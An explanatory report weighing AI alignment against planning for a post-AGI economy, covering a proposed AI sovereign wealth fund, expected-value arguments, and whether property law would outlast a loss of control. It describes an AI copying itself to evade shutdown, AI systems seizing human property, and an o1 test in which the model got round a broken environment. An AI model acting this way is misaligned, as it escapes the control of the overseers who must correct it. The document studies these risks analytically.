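# Must Alignment Be Solved Before Planning the Post-AGI Economy?

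## What the dispute is about

People who expect artificial intelligence to become far more capable disagree about which problem to work on first. Some would first make sure that people keep control of future AI systems, while others would first settle how people will earn, own and live once those systems do most paid work. The disagreement applies to a specific policy now under discussion in the United States, a national dividend paid from taxes on AI companies.

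On 18 June 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator, introduced a bill for such a dividend, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. It would impose a one-time tax requiring the largest AI companies to give half of their stock to a publicly owned fund, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. AP (2026) reported that the tax would apply to any company with $200 million a year in AI sales, and that a seven-person commission would run the fund and vote its shares. Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion. A payout of 5% a year would come to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each person in the country. The title of a critical article in Reason, *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), gives this amount as monthly rather than yearly. The article also points out that the bill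 would probably depress the value of the companies it taxes.

If people keep control of AI, the value of this dividend depends on what the companies earn, whether a later Congress repeals the law, and what $1,000 buys. If AI systems escape human control, its value is much harder to estimate. The dividend is a legal claim, so people receive it only as long as somebody keeps the share register, sends the money and obeys a court that orders payment. AI systems that nobody can overrule might go on honouring the claim, ignore it, or kill everyone who could receive the money.

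### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people do. For example, an AGI could take over a small firm's bookkeeping, contracts and product design without anyone building a separate system for each.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. An example would be a system that finds in a month the treatments that would take the world's medical laboratories fifty years. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (April 2026) defined superintelligence more loosely, as software that can outperform humans at all kinds of tasks, and noted that it did not exist. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, prefers the phrase "powerful AI".

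Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers or users intend. If a landlord asks an AI system to shorten the wait for repairs, an aligned system might schedule the plumbers better, while a misaligned one might mark requests as finished without getting the taps fixed. The intentions don't have to be good, so an aligned system controlled by a dictator does what the dictator wants. Some writers use the word more broadly. The online essay *Capitalism is only the first of our problems*, for example, discusses aligning AI with the best interests of humankind. In that broader sense, aligned AI would look after people almost by definition, which would leave less for economic policy to do. This report uses the narrower sense, which doesn't imply that aligned AI would look after people.

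Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems that shape their future. For example, a system that runs a country's electricity grid might copy itself to computers its operators cannot reach and keep working after they order it to shut down. People can also lose control without a revolt. *Capitalism is only the first of our problems* describes a slower route, in which people hand over one task after another because the machines do them well, and willingly pass a point of no return.

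Alignment and control can each exist without the other. A misaligned system may be weak enough for its operators to switch off. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, warned in November 2026 that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be difficult to control if it far exceeded human understanding. The company therefore proposed limiting how far AI may surpass human abilities until developers show that their safeguards are good enough.

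An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of nearly all the value the future could have had. Examples include a plague that kills everyone and a worldwide tyranny that no later generation could overthrow. Losing control of AI could lead to such a catastrophe, but people could also cause one while fully in control of their AI systems.

Existential safety is the work of making such catastrophes less likely, including alignment research and rules on dangerous AI. Amodei proposes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that outside experts test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that failed.

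### What the economic transition includes

The economic transition is the change to an economy in which AI does most paid work, along with the accompanying policies for income, ownership and work. It begins with lost wages. *Capitalism is only the first of our problems* gives the usual explanation, which its author admits is simplified. Customers mostly buy the cheaper of two equal products, so an employer who can get the same work from AI for less money must switch or lose customers to a rival who does. This holds even if every employer would rather keep its staff.

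Income support replaces some of what workers lose. Unemployment insurance and basic income, a regular payment to everyone, are the best-known forms.

If machines produce most of what an economy sells, wages matter less and most of the income goes to whoever owns the AI capital: the models, the data centres and the shares in the companies that run them. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* refers to those who "own the robots". Sanders would widen ownership by law. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggests a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, but presents its ideas as early and exploratory. Anthropic has voluntarily promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund if its stockholders agree. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* noted that the AI companies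 had not yet worked out who would choose the beneficiaries of such plans.

The proposals all raise money through taxation but differ in what they tax. Sanders would take company stock, so the public would share in any later growth of the companies. Amodei mentions taxes on "relevant companies" and a higher tax on capital gains. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes another bill, which would put an excise on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. The revenue would rise and fall with the use of AI, and would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

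None of this works without institutions to assess the tax, hold the shares, keep a list of who gets paid, and enforce the law against companies worth close to a trillion dollars each. Many of the systems for doing this are old. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company statement that shares its title with Amodei's essay, calls for modern benefit systems that can grow quickly and for statistical agencies that can detect job losses from AI as they happen.

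### Relief for workers and a lasting settlement

"Planning the post-AGI economy" can refer to two different tasks. One is providing relief for workers who lose pay or employment now. The other is designing a lasting settlement for a world in which human labour earns little.

Anthropic's economic framework sets out responses to three levels of disruption. At about 5% unemployment, Anthropic recommends training grants, easier occupational licensing, incentives for firms that keep their staff, and wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a laid-off worker takes a lower-paid job. At 10%, it prioritizes larger unemployment insurance, with extra help for particular industries and for basic needs. If unemployment rises to unprecedented levels, the company expects policy to shift from temporary support to replacing the income of a large share of the workforce. It lists basic income,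 sovereign wealth funds and shared equity as candidates, but says it is less certain of the right answers at this level.

A post-AGI economic settlement would differ from existing wage and unemployment insurance in kind as well as size. Wage insurance depends on the worker finding another job. Unemployment insurance depends on most claimants being hired again and on enough other people earning wages to fund it. Where human labour earns little, these conditions don't hold. A settlement would then have to support most of the population for as long as labour earned little, and its money would have to come mainly from capital.

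Sanders's dividend falls between the two. At $1,000 a year, it would supplement wages but could not replace them. To pay each person $1,000 a month at the same 5% rate, the fund would need to be about twelve times as large, or roughly $84 trillion. The senator's office hopes that growth in the companies will eventually let the fund guarantee everyone a decent standard of living.

The dispute over whether alignment must come first is mostly about the long-term economic settlement. A worker who loses her job this year needs rent next month whatever AI systems can do in ten years, so someone who thinks it useless to design the economy of 2050 before alignment is solved can still consistently support wage insurance.

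### Three meanings of "first"

"Alignment first" is an ambiguous slogan, and so is "workers first".

"First" can mean that one thing has value only if another succeeds. *Capitalism is only the first of our problems* uses the word this way when it claims that no economic solution will matter "if we don't get alignment right first". This kind of condition does not determine which work has to be done first. A pension is worth something to a person only if they live to retire, yet they have to pay into it long before they know whether they will.

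It may also mean earlier in time. Job losses could come before superintelligence, and a legislature could pass a dividend before researchers solve alignment. Coming sooner does not make a problem larger, though it may leave less time to deal with it.

Or "first" may mean that alignment should get the next dollar or the next researcher. That depends on how much difference the extra dollar or researcher would make, and the size of the problem is only part of that. A foundation with a million dollars to give might think alignment is by far the more serious problem and still pay for a study of public wealth funds, if it believed that alignment research already had more money than it could use well.

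Much of the disagreement arises because people switch between these meanings. *Capitalism is only the first of our problems* moves from a condition (economic solutions fail without alignment) to a ranking of concerns (alignment is the central one) with little argument connecting them. The other side does this too. In a Mint commentary on the White House's new office for AI threats, Glenn Hubbard, an economist at Columbia University, and Luke Pardue of the Aspen Economic Strategy Group say that failing to support workers may mean "we never reach the promised AI era at all", which is a condition. They also call the workers' problems more immediate, which is a claim about time, and ask policymakers to give those problems equal focus, which is a claim about how to divide effort.

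Each of these claims may be true, but none implies the others. Even if solving alignment is a necessary condition, deciding how much to spend on it requires knowing how much extra money would improve the chance of success, how much others already spend on it, and how much harm would come from delaying economic planning.

### Three views

The survival-first view is that existential safety, above all alignment, should take priority over planning the economic transition. Its supporters reason that a misaligned superintelligence would void every arrangement for income and ownership.

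The transition-first view is that the economic transition should take priority over existential safety. Its supporters argue that the harm to workers is nearer and more certain, and that a society that handles it badly may lose the ability to govern AI.

Supporters of the parallel view think people should work on both alignment and planning for the post-AGI economy now, and divide their effort according to how much additional work on each would achieve. They reason that each includes tasks that cannot wait until the other is finished.

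Few public figures hold the first or second view in a pure form. Sanders wants both the dividend and a ban on developing superintelligence, as McQue reported in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (2026). OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026 warns of both job losses and loss of control, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Anthropic published its safety and economic proposals as a pair and calls them "two sides of the same challenge". Even Hubbard and Pardue, who come closest to putting the economy first, describe guardrails against AI that destroys humanity as important, and ask only that policymakers give workers as much attention.

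## The survival-first argument, premise by premise

The argument behind the survival-first view is older than the debate about AI and jobs. Philosophers first made it about every kind of existential catastrophe. People working on alignment then narrowed it to AI, and by 2026 it was appearing in discussions of basic income and worker ownership.

### Bostrom's rule and Ord's timetable

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, set out the most compact version of the argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He proposed that people who want to do good impartially follow a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning "any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe". According to *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), Bostrom made a stronger claim in an earlier essay, *Astronomical Waste*. There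 he called reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", though only for utilitarians who add up everyone's welfare and judge a gamble purely by its average payoff.

Someone who followed maxipok strictly would have no reason to turn a stingy post-AGI economy into a generous one, so long as neither amounted to an existential catastrophe. Bostrom defends this by arguing that likely futures may divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. He suggested that many reasonably good civilisations would gradually move towards the best available path. If so, later generations will correct a poor economic settlement.

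MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Against Maxipok*, object that the whole rule depends on this assumption. A permanent dictator, for instance, might learn what a good society looks like and not care. *Beyond Existential Risk* includes a numerical case against the rule. Suppose new bioweapons give small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would lock in authoritarian control and make future civilisation 5% less valuable. Under Maxipok, we should accept the world government, but if survival without it is worth 1, refusing it has an expected value of 0.99 and accepting it only 0.95.

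The philosopher Toby Ord developed Bostrom's priority into a sequence of steps in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He argues that humanity should first reach existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". A "long reflection" would follow, in which people take their time to work out what kind of future they want, and only then would they try to bring it about. In *The Long Reflection*, an excerpt from the book, Ord (2020) writes of persecution, political inequality and cruelty to animals that "we can end them—if we survive".

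Ord's timetable gives less support to postponing economic policy than it may seem to. In a Future of Life Institute interview about *The Precipice*, he counted humanity becoming stuck in a dystopia, "perhaps through economic or political systems", as an existential catastrophe. Preventing an economy that permanently shuts most people out of a decent life could therefore be part of reaching existential security.

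In passages collected in *What is existential security*, Ord calculates that a steady existential risk of 1% per century would give humanity only another 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. He thinks reaching this kind of security requires major changes to norms and institutions, and says people can work on those changes while they deal with the immediate dangers.

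Critics doubt that the phases can be kept separate. According to the EA Forum's reference entry *Long reflection*, which cites Felix Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson, removing nearly all existential risk would almost certainly require large, irreversible decisions about matters such as global governance. Ord wants people to leave those decisions for the long reflection.

### A minimally safe AI first

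People who work on alignment have given the argument a more technical form. In an online exchange in 2022, one side proposed building a minimally safe AI first and settling humanity's values later. The AI would be aligned just well enough to take one limited but powerful action that stopped anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Supporters gave the deliberately crude example of a system that melts the world's large computing clusters. They expected, at best, a period of three months to two years in which only a few organisations had AGI, and thought one of them would have to act within it.

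The supporters argued that once minimal alignment was solved, humanity could take as long as it liked over everything else, including the much harder job of building an AI that acts on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. They would therefore have advised a researcher equally good at both to work on minimal alignment.

Their critic thought such a pause would not last. Whoever ran the minimally safe AI would become a kind of world government with no settled view of how to govern, and would be tempted to use the AI for other purposes. The critic wanted to work out the theory of humanity's values before anyone built AGI. The supporters replied that a rushed theory might permanently lock in a mistaken view of those values, whereas a pause would at least give people the option of waiting.

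The critic's worry matters a great deal for economic policy because people would still need incomes during the pause, and somebody would have to decide who got how much. An organisation with the world's only AGI would be hard to overrule on that decision.

### The argument applied to redistribution

*Capitalism is only the first of our problems* applies the survival-first argument to current economic proposals, which it sorts into redistribution and pre-distribution. Redistribution means taxing AI and sharing the proceeds through a basic income, a dividend or a wealth fund. Pre-distribution means spreading access to AI tools, or ownership of them, before the market divides up the income, for example through open-source models, public AI services and worker-owned firms. The paper favors pre-distribution because people with their own AI tools would keep a reason to work, while unearned income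 would discourage them, but it offers this as an opinion and doesn't defend it at length.

Both kinds of remedy divide wealth among people, but the author is more worried about how power will be divided between people and AI. In the author's view, even a world in which half of all workers have lost their jobs and the richest 1% collect the profits would be a stage on the way to something worse. AI systems would then replace the heads of the AI companies too, leaving no human in charge. The author therefore claims that economic remedies won't matter without alignment.

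This is reasonable to say about a world in which people have lost control, but it is in tension with the author's preference for pre-distribution. Pre-distribution only works if it comes early. Once a few companies own the models and the data centres, spreading ownership means taking it from them, which is redistribution. A reader who accepts the essay's economics therefore has a reason to start working on ownership soon, whatever the state of alignment research. The author doesn't tell anyone to wait, and says that working on capitalism or the job market "certainly isn't a bad thing to do".

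### The misaligned-or-aligned dilemma

Anyone who argues for waiting must also say what happens to the economy if alignment succeeds. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) state this half of the argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* in order to answer it. They expect that AI capable of doing research will compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, and they list problems this would bring, including new weapons, attempts by small groups to seize power, and concentrated wealth. They then imagine a sceptic who thinks only alignment needs work now, because a badly misaligned superintelligence would take over and make the other problems irrelevant, while people could use an aligned one to solve them.

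Leaving a problem until aligned superintelligence can help solve it is called deferral, or "punting" in MacAskill and Moorhouse's terms.

The dilemma is powerful because it seems to make probabilities unnecessary. If economic preparation achieves nothing whether AI is aligned or misaligned, it achieves nothing however likely each case is. But the dilemma fails if preparation does even a little good in one of the two cases, because its value then depends on how much good it does and how likely that case is.

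MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that deferring work is often sensible. If AI will soon make drug discovery far faster, a laboratory that expands its manual search for new drugs helps only the patients who fall ill before then. Some economic work seems similar, since nobody needs to draft the tax tables for 2050 today if an AI system could draft better ones in an afternoon. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think other problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them, or will become much harder if people wait.

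The dilemma also leaves out the years before superintelligence exists, when weaker AI could already do much of the paid work. In those years there would be no aligned superintelligence to solve the problem and no misaligned one to make it irrelevant.

### The argument in four premises

Put together, the pieces make this argument:

1. If people lose control of AI, the economic plans they made beforehand become worthless.
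2. If AI is aligned, people can use it to settle economic questions later.
3. Waiting until then costs nothing important.
4. Extra effort now can still improve the odds of alignment.

Therefore extra effort should go to alignment now, and planning for the post-AGI economy should wait.

Premise 1 covers the case where AI is misaligned, and premises 2 and 3 cover the case where it is aligned. Together, these three premises imply that planning now achieves nothing. Premise 4 is that the effort could be put to better use.

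Suppose premise 1 is false, and AI systems that nobody can overrule continue to respect property and pay dividends. Then who owned shares before people lost control could matter enormously, since nobody could change the distribution afterwards. Economic planning would work partly as insurance against failed alignment. Alignment could still deserve priority, because keeping control might be worth far more than dividends, but supporters of the argument could no longer call planning useless if alignment fails. Whether any economic arrangement would survive a loss of control is a separate, difficult question.

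The weak point in premise 2 is the word "can". An aligned superintelligence might well be able to design a fair and stable economy, but the argument also needs someone to ask for that design and the people with the power to carry it out to agree. Alignment in the narrow sense guarantees neither. If the system answers to a handful of owners who would rather keep the income, it will help them keep it. If premise 2 fails, solving alignment could leave most people poor with no prospect of relief, and planning beforehand might have been their best chance to prevent that.

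Premise 3 can fail even if premise 2 is true. An AI system in 2045 might write an excellent housing policy for a government that sincerely wants one, but it could not give back the ten years a family had spent without a home. Losses that make the later solution impossible are a more serious problem for the argument than temporary ones like this. For example, the owners of AI capital might agree to heavy taxes while they still need workers and voters, but refuse once they don't. If such losses are likely, some of the planning has to happen before anyone knows whether alignment will succeed.

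Without premise 4, premises 1 to 3 still imply that economic planning is pointless, but they give nobody a reason to work on alignment. For instance, if nobody knows which alignment research would help, an extra researcher would achieve nothing in either field. People who argue for putting alignment first tend to emphasize how bad failure would be, but they also need to show that another year of work would make failure less likely.

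The conclusion also depends on the assumption that the same effort could go to either task. This is true of a foundation's money and roughly true of a politician's attention, but much less true of people who have already trained in another field. A specialist in pension law who stops working on public wealth funds does not become an alignment researcher, so alignment research gains very little.

### Why a necessary condition is not enough

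Alignment may be necessary for everything else, which gives the argument much of its appeal, but that doesn't settle how to divide effort. Similarly, people have to live to retirement to use a pension, but that isn't a reason to put off paying into one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss a case of this within AI safety itself, where people have to decide what goal to align AI with as well as how to align it. Some safety advocates call the choice of goal secondary, since it is of no use until somebody knows how to align superhuman AI at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that its usefulness depends on solving alignment but deny that this makes it unimportant. For example, an AI system told to obey both the US Constitution and the president might receive a presidential order that may be unconstitutional. They think people should work out in advance what the system should do, and the same reasoning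 applies to instructions about who may use AI to gather wealth or power.

Dependence on alignment reduces the expected value of planning. If alignment has a 70% chance of success, a plan that works only in an aligned world has 70% of the value it would have if alignment were certain. If the chance is 10%, it has only 10% of that value. Pessimists about alignment therefore have a better case than optimists for setting economic plans aside. But they may have more trouble with premise 4. If they are pessimistic because nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, they have to explain why a little more effort would help.

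### A worked example

A small calculation helps show what the choice depends on. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose alignment succeeds with probability 0.7. An aligned world with a working economic plan is worth 1, and a misaligned world is worth 0. An aligned world without a plan is worth 0.5, unless AI makes up the loss, which it does with probability *q*. A unit of effort on planning produces a working plan with probability 0.2. The same effort on alignment raises its chance of success from 0.70 to 0.72.

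A formula in *Beyond Existential Risk* splits the gain from any action into the part that comes from avoiding catastrophe more often and the part that comes from a better future when people do avoid it:

gain = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K is the expected value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript 0 stands for doing nothing and 1 for taking the action. Here alignment work changes only P, and planning changes only K.

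If *q* = 0.9, aligned AI very probably repairs whatever the missing plan would have fixed. An aligned world without a plan is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 on average, so alignment work gains 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019. Planning has a 0.2 chance of lifting 0.95 to 1, and this only matters if alignment succeeds, so planning gains 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.007, much less than alignment work.

If *q* is 0.5 and everything else stays the same, an aligned world without a plan is worth 0.75. Alignment work then gains 0.02 × 0.75 = 0.015, and planning gains 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.035, more than twice as much.

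| Chance that AI repairs the gap (*q*) | Value of an aligned world without a plan | Gain from a unit of planning | Gain from a unit of alignment work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.007 | 0.019 |
| 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.0175 | 0.0175 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.070 | 0.010 |

Changing *q* alone can reverse whether alignment work or planning is the better use of effort. In every row of the table, loss of control makes every plan worthless and alignment is necessary for any value, yet planning is the better use of effort whenever *q* is below 0.75. Alignment work also gains a little less as *q* falls, because it raises the chance of reaching a world that is worth less.

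The probability *q* combines premises 2 and 3. For AI to repair the gap, the people who control it must want the repair and be able to make it, and the damage must still be reversible when they try. Someone can seem to agree strongly with the survival-first argument and still have a *q* just low enough to favor planning. For example, if they are 90% sure that the people in control will be willing and able, and 80% sure that, if so, the damage will still be reversible, then *q* = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

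Changing the other numbers can push the answer in either direction. One chance in five of a working plan may be too high, since a legislature would have to pass the plan and later ones would have to keep it. At one chance in twenty, planning comes out ahead only if *q* is below about 0.27. If a unit of alignment work added half a percentage point instead of two, planning would come out ahead even at *q* = 0.9, at 0.007 versus a little under 0.005.

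Alignment work can still be worth more than planning if premise 1 is relaxed. Suppose a working plan preserved a tenth of the full value even after people lost control. This would add 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006 to the value of planning, bringing it to 0.013 at *q* = 0.9, still less than the 0.019 from alignment work. The plan would have to preserve a fifth of the full value for planning to match alignment work.

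## Whether economic arrangements would outlast a loss of control

If people lost control of AI, how much an economic plan could preserve would depend on why any person or AI system would keep honouring it.

### What keeps a claim alive

A legal claim such as Sanders's dividend is worth something only while somebody is both able and willing to enforce it.

Ordinary people can now pressure those who enforce the rules in two ways. They can stop working, which costs employers profit and governments tax revenue. They can also vote a government out, or refuse its orders if they are clerks, police officers or soldiers. AI that does most paid work would weaken the first kind of pressure even if it were perfectly aligned. Losing control of AI would remove the second, because systems that nobody could overrule would then run payments, share registers and weapons.

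Some people think human incomes could survive a loss of control over AI. One argument is that AI systems would still gain from trading with people. Another is that they would keep property law for their own reasons.

### What comparative advantage does and doesn't promise

The case for trade rests on David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage: two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates this with two imaginary countries in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*.

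| Hours of work needed | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To have 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To have 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

With trade, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs and no buns, while Freedonia makes 15 hotdogs and 60 buns. Sylvania swaps 15 hotdogs for 30 buns. Both countries save time because they give up different amounts of one good to make the other. In the time it takes to make one hotdog, Freedonia can make 2.25 buns, but Sylvania can make only 1.5. By trading at two buns per hotdog, each country gets the good it is relatively worse at in less time than it would take to make it at home. If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at making both goods, its ratio would still be 2.25 and both countries would still save time by trading.

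By the same logic, people could have something to sell however far AI pulled ahead of them. But the law doesn't imply that they could live on the proceeds. For example, a Sylvanian who works ten hours a day makes six hotdogs with buns on her own and ends up with about 6.7 if she trades. If she needs eight a day to stay alive, she starves even though trade makes her better off.

The example also assumes that she uses her kitchen and fields for free. Suppose machines on the same plot of land could make 1,000 hotdogs with buns a day. To rent the plot, she would have to outbid the machines' owner, which she could not do if she made fewer than seven a day. No employer would put her to work there either. But if she owned the plot, she could rent it to the machines' owner and live very well. Whether people could live in such an economy would therefore depend mainly on what they owned and whether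 they could keep it.

Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage assumes that each side keeps its own labour and land and trades only if it wants to, so it can't show whether people would keep theirs after losing control. The theory leaves out invasion. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans in the Americas could invade, and that the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more to them than the land. He also mentions horses, which people sent to glue factories when their work no longer covered the cost of their hay. A party strong enough to seize what it wants will compare the gains from trade with the gains from seizure, minus its losses from fighting.

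### Yudkowsky's sunlight argument

In the essay, Yudkowsky argues mainly against the hope that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only that fraction of its energy. Yudkowsky compares this with the businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, which he puts at $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is about $77, and Arnault does not send $77 to everyone who would like it.

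Offering something in return might not help. Arnault would pay $77 for a cookie only if he wanted one and couldn't buy it for less elsewhere. Likewise, to keep Earth's sunlight through trade, people would have to use it to make something a superintelligence valued more than whatever it could make with the same light.

The argument requires at least one AI to want nearly all the light. Yudkowsky expects this because AI companies train for persistence, which helps systems solve hard problems and makes them more profitable. He cites a hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model in which the target computer failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model found another way in, started a new copy of the target and had it print the answer. The incident is good evidence that training can produce persistence at an assigned task, but much weaker evidence that an AI would want the output of a star.

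Yudkowsky says he is refuting one bad argument for safety, and he does. An AI with no interest in sparing people won't do so just because it would take few resources. But the small amount needed would matter a great deal if the AI cared about people even slightly. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth, would power the bodies of everyone alive.

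The comparison with Arnault, though, overlooks the difference between refusing to give and taking, which matters for property. Arnault won't give strangers $77, but he doesn't rob them of it, even though he could hire enough men to do so. People already use Earth's sunlight and own the land it falls on, so an AI that wanted the sunlight would have to take it from them. Defenders of property law try to answer whether anything would deter the AI from doing so.

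### Why AI systems might keep property law

The Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes a 2009 blog post in which the economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument. He compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property. Hanson thought people could live comfortably on their "retirement income" if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law they applied to people.

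Guive Assadi gives the fullest version of the argument in *The case for AI property rights*. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which has an interest in continued AI development because it sells training environments to AI laboratories. He proposes giving advanced AI systems the right to earn wages and own property. They would then have savings and contracts to lose if property became insecure.

Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize the wealth of Alaska, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution to make this legal and easily win a war. He thinks the main reason is that everyone else would wonder who was next and stop working and investing. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he describes what followed when the Bolsheviks confiscated land and factories after 1917. Industrial output fell by 80%, the grain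 harvest by 40%, and the population of Moscow and what is now St Petersburg by almost 60%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the confiscations probably don't account for the whole collapse.

Fear of losing their own property could lead AI systems to protect the property of people who no longer produced anything. Newer models would keep replacing older ones, so an AI with savings could expect to become obsolete too. If other AIs had already agreed to take obsolete humans' property, it would have reason to think they would take its own. Even an AI that was sure of its position might employ weaker ones, which could strike or demand higher wages once they felt unsafe.

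This argument is strong because it doesn't require AI systems to like people or need their work. A related proposal by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, relies on continuing trade between people and AI. They concede that property and contract rights are "not a panacea".

Assadi also accepts that his argument fails if one AI outgrows all the others, because it would have nobody to reassure, or if AI systems can coordinate perfectly, because property law would then serve no purpose among them. He puts the chance of a sudden, self-reinforcing leap in AI software at only 5–10%, partly because the supply of chips could not grow fast enough. He expects AI systems to work alongside people for a long time and to become dependent on human property law along the way. The faster progress that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect would leave much less time for that dependence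 to develop.

His historical examples support this. The British let some Indian royal houses keep their lands until 1948, and neither the Mongols nor the Conquistadors took everything from the peoples they conquered. The clearest case he finds of total expropriation that benefited the conquerors is Tasmania, where Europeans in the 19th century suddenly met a small, isolated population with very simple technology and no authorities to negotiate with. He concludes that people would be in most danger from a separate, very powerful society of AI systems that appeared suddenly. But even in his milder cases, many conquered people lost most of what they had.

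### Whether superintelligences could agree to exclude people

The obvious reply is that AI systems could keep property law for themselves and drop it for humans. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes this argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*. If you saw a farmer take eggs from his own hen, you would not conclude that he might steal from you. In a worse example from human history, the United States protected white citizens' property for generations while it allowed them to own other people.

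The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also explains that the AI systems might reassure each other by inspecting one another's minds, redesigning themselves so that others could check their honesty, or jointly building a new AI to represent them all. People could do none of this, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from a trick. Yudkowsky and Soares compare property rights over superintelligences to laws that give mice ownership of most of a city and require its human residents to obey the mice. They can't say when or how the mice would lose the city, but they are confident that it would happen.

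Assadi doubts that AI systems could trust each other so easily. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and one party could hide a back door in a jointly built enforcer. But for people to lose their property, AI systems would need only enough trust to agree to exclude one group, humans, who are easy to distinguish from AI.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested another line, between those who still do useful work and those who don't. Assadi answered that every AI could expect to end up among those who don't. Filan then asked what would happen if AI progress eventually ran out, or if some AI systems never became obsolete. The strongest systems could also gain more from conquest than human conquerors do, since they could run copies of themselves on the hardware they seized. Assadi replied that weaker systems might threaten to destroy their own hardware before it could be seized, and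 both men left open how strong that threat would be.

The protection from property law depends on AI systems fearing obsolescence and finding it hard to verify each other's intentions. Both seem likely to weaken as AI improves. Property law might hold for years among many AI systems of similar ability and then fail. Nobody has evidence from a comparable case, and the analogies with Alaskans, mice and hens mostly reflect what each writer already expects.

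Even if Assadi is right, his argument applies more strongly to some economic arrangements than to others. Governments often cut welfare benefits without making people fear that they will lose their homes. AI systems could therefore abolish a basic income paid from yearly taxes and still leave property secure. Shares that people already owned would be safer, which is a reason to prefer a public wealth fund or individual shareholdings to a promise of future transfers. The argument doesn't cover people who owned nothing when humans lost control.

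In AXRP, Assadi accepts that under his proposal people could own the companies that make AI but not the AI systems, which would earn their own wages. Shares in those companies would then pay less unless the AI systems passed some of their wages back. More importantly for premise 1, legislators would have to write these rights into law while people still controlled the law. If the proposal worked, people would survive because of an economic arrangement made before they lost control.

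### Growiec and Prettner's model of doom

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of extinction is worth accepting for much faster economic growth. They study "transformative AI", which can do every economically valuable task better than people. They call it aligned if its goals fit the long-run flourishing of humankind, a stricter standard than doing what its developers intend.

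Their scenarios branch at four points. Transformative AI arrives with probability p₁. If it arrives, it takes over with probability p₂, meaning that it makes the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere. Its goals are wrong from the start with probability p₃. If they start out right, there is still a probability p₄ that the AI is "non-corrigible", so that nobody can correct its goals when they later turn out to be mistaken. The chance of doom, by which they mean extinction or permanent disempowerment, is then:

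p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each probability is one half, the chance of doom is about 19%. A third of that risk comes from AI that was well aligned when it took over.

Doom can come long after an AI takeover. In the simplest of Growiec and Prettner's five failure modes, the AI's goals give no weight to people, and they die at once. In another, the AI supplies most of what people need but its goals omit something vital, such as fresh water, and people live until it finds a way to stop providing the water. A third AI counts something lethal, perhaps an addictive drug, as a benefit to people. A fourth causes growth whose side effects slowly become more dangerous. The last stops working and leaves people with machines they can't operate.

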